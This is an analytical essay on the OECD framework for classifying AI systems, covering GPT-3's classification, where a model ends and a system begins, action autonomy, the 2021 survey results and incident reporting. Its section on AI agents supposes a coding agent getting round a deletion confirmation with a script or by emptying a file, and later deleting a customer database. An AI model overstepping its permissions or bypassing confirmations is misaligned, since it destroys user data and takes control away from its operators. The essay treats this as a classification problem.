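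GPT-3's filtered text is "medium" on the OECD's scale, which means hundreds of gigabytes. The unfiltered text falls between "medium" and the next category, "large", which means tens of petabytes, or tens of thousands of terabytes. For a terabyte dataset, it is better to record the actual size. The OECD also treats scale as one sign of how general a system is, but it rated a system that manages a single manufacturing plant "medium". If GPT-3 were labelled correctly, both systems would have the same rating for scale.

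"Deterministic" is wrong for the way people normally use GPT-3 to write. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. OpenAI published sample texts that GPT-3 generated with a temperature of 1 and a cut-off of 0.85. This cut-off means the software selects tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to at least 85%, and draws only from those. If the top three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, it would keep all three and discard the rest.

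GPT-3 and a credit model can both calculate probabilities, but the credit model can give the same application the same score every time, while GPT-3 can start two different stories from one prompt. Someone testing GPT-3 for harmful output therefore has to run each prompt many times, although the label "deterministic" implies that one run is enough. The label would fit if the software always chose the most probable token. The OECD's definition of "probabilistic" isn't a perfect fit either, since it describes uncertainty over which of several models explains the data, and GPT-3 is one model with a random choice of token at the end.

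The OECD's answer that GPT-3 evolves during operation conflicts with how the model works. Brown and colleagues tested it without changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. They put instructions in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. They call this in-context learning and leave open whether the model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training. Either way, the weights stay the same and the next user's prompt starts from the same model, so the correct answer would be "no evolution during operation". OpenAI could later release a retrained version, but that would be a new model to classify.

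Two other answers are questionable. The OECD calls GPT-3 statistical, but also says its developers built it from data "augmented by human-encoded knowledge", which the framework describes as a hybrid approach. Brown and colleagues call the training unsupervised, but even that fits the framework's definition poorly, because the model learns to predict the next token and doesn't group texts by similarity.

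Identifiability is marked "not applicable", although the training text includes a large crawl of the web, which inevitably contains information about named people. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, a later model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Some of these disputes depend on what counts as the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's, and that the OECD's own line between model and system has moved:

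- In 2019 a model was a representation of a system's environment. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs.
- In 2022 the classification framework kept the 2019 definition of a model almost unchanged, but its diagram put "AI model" where the operational logic had been.
- In 2024 a model became "a core component" that a system uses to infer outputs from inputs. It could now be almost any function from inputs to outputs, whether or not it represented an environment.

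The OECD acknowledged in its 2024 memorandum that people interpret the word "model" differently. The 2022 framework avoids some of this ambiguity by separating the model itself from the processes of building and using it, but its AI Model dimension covers all three.

Sun and colleagues define a neural network model more narrowly, as its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. This definition includes weights but excludes prompts, temperature settings and documents that the software looks up while answering. A database of such documents can be a component of the wider system, but a user's prompt is only data the system processes. The proposal is less clear on safety filters, which are part of the model in some cases in one table but part of the system in the discussion of European law. Unlike the OECD framework, it doesn't cover rule-based systems.

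The definition someone chooses can change how they answer the framework's questions. On the narrow definition, GPT-3 is arguably deterministic, because the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities, and the random draw from them happens outside the model. But the OECD asks whether people use the model "in a deterministic or probabilistic manner", so the answer has to take the draw into account.

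A shop's chatbot with fixed weights and a price list that changes daily raises a similar problem, because the system's answers evolve even though its model doesn't. The OECD's revised 2023 definition treats adaptiveness as a property of systems, whereas the 2022 framework covers evolution only under AI Model. The price list fits best under Data and Input, as data updated from time to time.

Responsibility is harder to settle. If the shop only writes instructions for a vendor's chatbot, it isn't clear whether it has customised the model and taken on the associated responsibilities. On the narrow definition it hasn't customised the model, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers, not the underlying model,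 because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

Anyone classifying a system can avoid much of the confusion by naming the component each answer refers to and who controls it. For the shop, the entry might be "weights: fixed, vendor; instructions and price list: updated daily, shop". This entry stays useful even if the OECD changes the boundary between the dimensions again.

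## Task and Output, and how the framework fared on real systems

Task and Output describes what an AI system does and who acts on the result. Its five criteria are the system's tasks, {composite systems}, action autonomy, core application area and {evaluation methods}. When the OECD tested the framework in 2021, autonomy produced less agreement than any other criterion except data quality. This happened even though the Task and Output criteria look easier than those on data and models, because someone who watches a system at work can answer most of them.

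### Tasks and composite systems

The OECD names seven tasks, and a system can perform more than one:

- Recognition sorts data such as images, speech or handwriting into categories.
- Event detection connects data points to find patterns or anomalies, such as a suspicious payment.
- Forecasting uses past behaviour to predict future outcomes, such as a machine breaking down.
- Personalisation builds a profile of an individual and adapts to it, usually by ranking things such as films or products.
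- Interaction support interprets and creates content for exchanges between people and machines, as chatbots do.
- Goal-driven optimisation looks for the best solution to a given goal, such as the cheapest delivery route.
- Reasoning with knowledge structures uses modelling and simulation to infer outcomes that may not appear in existing data, as an expert system for medical diagnosis does.

The task categories overlap. The OECD lists recruitment systems under reasoning, but software that predicts which applicants will stay longest also fits under forecasting. The reasoning category is narrower than its name suggests, since the OECD means causal reasoning that uses techniques beyond machine learning.

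A system's task matters for policy because different tasks carry different risks. Recognition needs representative data, and personalisation can limit people to things they already like. An optimiser with a badly specified goal may act in ways its developers didn't intend, and the OECD says such systems may need limits on their power if their abilities grow exponentially.

A composite system combines several tasks, and sometimes actions. Software that flags a suspicious payment performs event detection, and if it also freezes the account, the OECD counts it as a control system. Other composite systems are content generators, autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and AI combined with internet-connected devices. The OECD warns that a developer can't plan and test a whole network of AI systems the way they can a single hybrid system.

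The testers in an early trial left the composite question out of their survey. In notes that the OECD (2021) published, they argued that a highly autonomous system combines tasks with actions by definition, so the question added only whether a system generates content. The OECD kept the criterion, in braces. Its worked examples support the testers, because all four have the same answer:

| Criterion | Credit scoring | AlphaGo Zero | Factory management | GPT-3 (creative writing) |
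|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Forecasting, reasoning | Forecasting, optimisation, reasoning | "All" | Reasoning, interaction support, recognition, personalisation |
| {Composite system} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action autonomy | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Application area | Human language technologies | Human language technologies or computer vision, to be confirmed | All four areas | Human language technologies |
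| {Evaluation methods} | Yes | Yes | Yes | To be determined |

The four application areas are human language technologies, computer vision, robotics, and automation or optimisation. Credit scoring is in the wrong area, because the OECD says the system uses structured data to make forecasts, which almost matches its description of automation and optimisation. AlphaGo Zero works on board positions, so neither language nor vision suits it.

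The question about evaluation methods has three possible answers: industry standards exist for this task and setting, only other methods exist, or no methods exist. A plain "yes" doesn't distinguish between the first two. A regulator would want to know which applies, because a bank that tests its scores against a shared standard is easier to compare with other banks than one that uses its own method.

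### Who has to act

Action autonomy is the degree to which a system can act on its output without human involvement. The OECD adapted its four levels from research on aviation:

| Level | Who must act |
|---|---|
| None | The human acts, and can use or ignore the output |
| Low | The system acts if a human agrees |
| Medium | The system acts unless a human vetoes it |
| High | The system acts with no human involved |

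Other writers define "autonomy" differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, notes that many of them follow the computer scientists Russell and Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A program that freezes bank accounts by a fixed rule, without human review, has high action autonomy but almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

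The OECD rates the autonomy of credit scoring "low", but the right level depends on how the lender uses the score. If an employee reads the score and then decides, the level is "none". If the software prepares a decision and issues it once an employee clicks "approve", the level is "low". If the software refuses applicants by itself, as at some online lenders, the level is "high", even if the model is identical. The OECD describes the system as helping to gauge creditworthiness, which sounds more like "none". GPT-3 also sounds more like "none", since a writer can use or ignore the text it produces.

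A high level of autonomy isn't necessarily dangerous, so *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) pairs autonomy with impact. AlphaGo Zero is high in autonomy because it chooses its own moves, but low in impact because those moves affect only a game of Go. A missile defence system is high in both.

### AI agents

Suppose a coding agent edits files freely but asks before deleting them. It has high autonomy when editing, or medium if the programmer is watching and can stop it, but low autonomy when deleting. It is better to give a level for each kind of action, for example "edit: high; delete: low", because a single level would hide either the safeguard (if high) or the fact that most of the work goes ahead without approval (if low).

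Even that entry records only what the agent has permission to do. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes an agent's capability, permissions and behaviour, which often differ. An agent may be able to run code and rewrite its own configuration while its operator allows it only routine tasks. The paper bases its levels on capability because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep an agent from using its full capabilities. The coding agent might delete a file by running a script that doesn't trigger the confirmation, or empty the file, which counts as an edit.

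The programmer most needs to know whether the old version can be recovered. Testers in the early trial suggested a question on reversibility, which they considered relevant to both impact and action autonomy. The final framework covers reversal only in the optionality criterion, under People and Planet, so someone who looks only at the autonomy level will miss it.

The OECD returned to the subject in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of agents with the parts of its own definition of an AI system. The OECD's post about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex goal and pursue it over long periods with little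 supervision.

The post suggests that future typologies could distinguish such systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. The 2022 framework already has a criterion close to each: action autonomy, the model's evolution in the field, industrial sector and breadth of deployment. But these criteria are spread across three dimensions, and breadth of deployment is measured more by organisations and places than by people.

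*Towards Agentic AI Governance* lists goal complexity as an attribute of agents and finds that writers also discuss long-term memory. The framework has no criterion for either, or for how long an agent works between human checks. An agent that asks for approval every minute and one that asks once a week could both be classified as having "low" autonomy.

### The 2021 survey

In a public consultation from 31 May to 30 June 2021, the OECD asked whether people could apply the core criteria "both consistently and reliably". It also ran an online survey in June. The OECD received more than 850 responses, but only 151 people finished classifying one of the seven systems it offered. Another 18 classified a system of their own choice.

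The number of respondents varied widely by system. A shopping recommendation engine had 51, AlphaGo Zero had 28, credit scoring had 26 and a voice assistant had 17. A tool that rates the quality of face images had 12, a system that predicts drug interactions had 10, and C-CORE, which finds icebergs in satellite pictures, had 7.

The OECD measured "consistency", the share of respondents who gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. For questions with two possible answers, it called consistency above 75% high and above 66% medium. For questions with three, the thresholds were 65% and 50%. When a criterion had several questions, the OECD averaged their scores.

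Agreement averaged 78% for tasks, 59% for model type, 56% for autonomy and 52% for data quality. The figure for tasks probably overstates agreement. Respondents could pick from seven tasks, and if the OECD averaged agreement on each one, the score would rise whenever respondents agreed that a task clearly didn't apply, such as conversation for a system that detects icebergs.

Averaging the published scores within each dimension gives:

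| Dimension | Scored questions | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | 6 | 70% |
| Economic Context | 3 | 71% |
| Data and Input | 9 | 66% |
| AI Model | 3 | 65% |
| Task and Output | 3 | 64% |

The OECD concluded that people were "significantly better" at classifying the first two dimensions consistently. The gap is only about five percentage points, and the OECD gives no statistical test with the claim. The averages also combine questions with different numbers of possible answers, and people are more likely to agree when there are only two.

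On questions with two possible answers, mean agreement was 74.5% in the first two dimensions and 75.6% in the other three, so the first two had no advantage. On questions with three possible answers, such as displacement potential in the first group and the structure of the data in the second, mean agreement was 67% and 58%. The OECD's claim therefore holds only for the three-answer questions.

Aiken provides better support for the claim. In a separate experiment, more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications using four schemes, including a version of the OECD's. Participants were better at classifying a system's context than its technical features, and Aiken checked their answers for accuracy as well as consistency.

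Chance also affects the agreement scores, because the OECD didn't correct for it. If seven people answered a two-way question by tossing coins, the more common answer would get 66% on average, compared with about 56% for 51 people. Some of C-CORE's agreement may therefore come from its sample of seven, in which one person changing their answer moves a score by 14 points.

Thirteen of the 37 rows in the OECD's survey results have no score, including those for sector, business function, evaluation methods and eight of the eleven questions on the AI model. Breadth of deployment isn't in the results. The survey therefore provides no evidence for or against these criteria.

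The OECD didn't follow the agreement scores closely when it chose which criteria to put in braces. "Discriminative or generative" got braces despite 80% agreement, perhaps because 31% of the responses were uncertain or blank. Autonomy, with 10% uncertain or blank, did not get braces, although agreement on it was far lower. No more than half of the respondents chose the same autonomy level for credit scoring, which is understandable because so much depends on the bank.

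Other tests of autonomy gave mixed results. In the early trial, 38 people recruited online classified three systems each, and a majority chose the correct level for all but two systems. In Aiken's larger experiment, people struggled with autonomy in every scheme, but did better when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". The June survey offered three answers, but the published framework has four levels, so the survey's 56% doesn't strictly apply to the final scale. A sensible precaution is to write out who must act, such as "refuses applicants unless an employee objects", and then add the label.

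### Why general systems are harder

The OECD also concluded that people agreed more about specific applications than about general ones. The scores support this: of the 24 scored questions, answers were highly consistent on 14 for credit scoring and 11 for AlphaGo Zero, but on only 7 for the voice assistant and 4 for the recommendation engine. Sample size may explain part of the recommendation engine's result, but not the voice assistant's, since the voice assistant had fewer respondents than credit scoring.

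A voice assistant might set a kitchen timer or call an ambulance. Two people who imagine different uses will disagree about who is affected and whether the function is critical, even if both understand the technology. Aiken likewise found that answers varied more when the description of a system did not specify a use.

GPT-3 posed the same problem for the OECD's own experts. They called it a general-purpose system that could in theory serve any sector, and had to assume a use, creative writing, before they could classify it. They noted that an application giving medical advice would need to be classified differently. Its sector would be health instead of information and communication, and the answer on critical functions could change from "no" to "yes".

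Some of the experts' answers describe GPT-3 in general rather than its use for creative writing. They gave the business function as "any" and included research and journalism in the business model. They also listed personalisation as a task, although a writing tool needn't build a profile of its user. Someone comparing this entry with a real writing app would have to work out which answers concern the app and which concern the model.

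Classifying a general model separately for each use is therefore safer. The answers about the data and model can mostly stay the same, but a company with fifty uses would still have to answer the contextual questions fifty times.

### Simpler schemes

That workload comes with a detailed scheme. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) sort classifications of AI into three models. A Switch determines only whether something counts as an AI system. A Ladder ranks uses by risk and applies stricter rules to riskier ones. A Matrix describes a system along several dimensions, and their main example is the earlier, four-dimension version of the OECD framework.

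"The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix: Models for Classifying AI Systems" judges the three models by fitness for purpose, simplicity and stability over time, and finds that none does well on all three. A Switch is simple but tends to cover too many systems or too few. A Ladder handles new technology well because it classifies systems by risk, but somebody has to assess that risk first. A Matrix gives policymakers the most information, but it takes more work and its categories can go out of date.

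The early trial gives some idea of that burden. People who gave up after reading the OECD framework or partway through using it accounted for 48% of incomplete responses, while those who dropped out after reading the alternatives accounted for only 10%. The number of systems can't explain the difference, because people assigned a two-dimension alternative had five to classify, compared with three for the OECD framework. The OECD itself acknowledges that a very accurate assessment may need information the average user doesn't have.

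The criticism is less damaging than it may seem, because Mökander and colleagues want to know which systems an organisation's AI rules should cover, and the OECD framework was never a good tool for that. A bank could use a Switch to list its AI systems and a Ladder to find the risky ones, then ask the 37 questions only about those. Mökander and colleagues expect such combinations, and point out that the European Union's draft AI Act already combined a Switch with a Ladder.

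### What survived in incident reports

The OECD itself cut criteria when it designed a form for reporting harm. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate criteria from the classification framework, two collections of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They sorted these into eight groups, five of which are the framework's dimensions. Of the 29 criteria they kept, ten had appeared in at least three of the four sources and 19 added details they considered essential.

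| Group | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and Planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic Context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and Input | 10 | 1 |
| AI Model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and Output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

Economic Context keeps only industry, business function, critical functions and breadth of deployment. People and Planet keeps affected stakeholders, harm to rights and the AI principles involved, but loses users' competency, optionality and displacement potential. Without optionality, there is no set place to record whether the people harmed could have refused the system.

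The technical dimensions shrank most. A reporter no longer has to describe where the data came from or the type of model, and is instead asked whether and how the incident was linked to the training data, the model or the interaction of several AI systems. That suits a journalist or a victim, who may have evidence that a system treated women worse without knowing how its developers built it. Usage rights are the only descriptive item left under AI Model.

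Perset and colleagues also improved some of the answer options. They added content generation to the list of tasks, which keeps the most useful part of the composite criterion. They also gave a country as an example of "broad" deployment, so a national tax authority's system now clearly fits that category.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, and all seven are in the metadata and harm groups, so someone can file a valid report without answering any questions from the five dimensions. This makes reporting easier, but regulators who want to compare incidents by sector or autonomy may find many of those fields blank.

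Autonomy remained as the system's "maximum autonomy level". For the coding agent, the entry would be "high", because it edits without asking. If the agent deleted a customer database, the entry would be the same whether the programmer had approved the deletion or the agent had bypassed the confirmation. The reporter would have to explain the difference in the free-text description.
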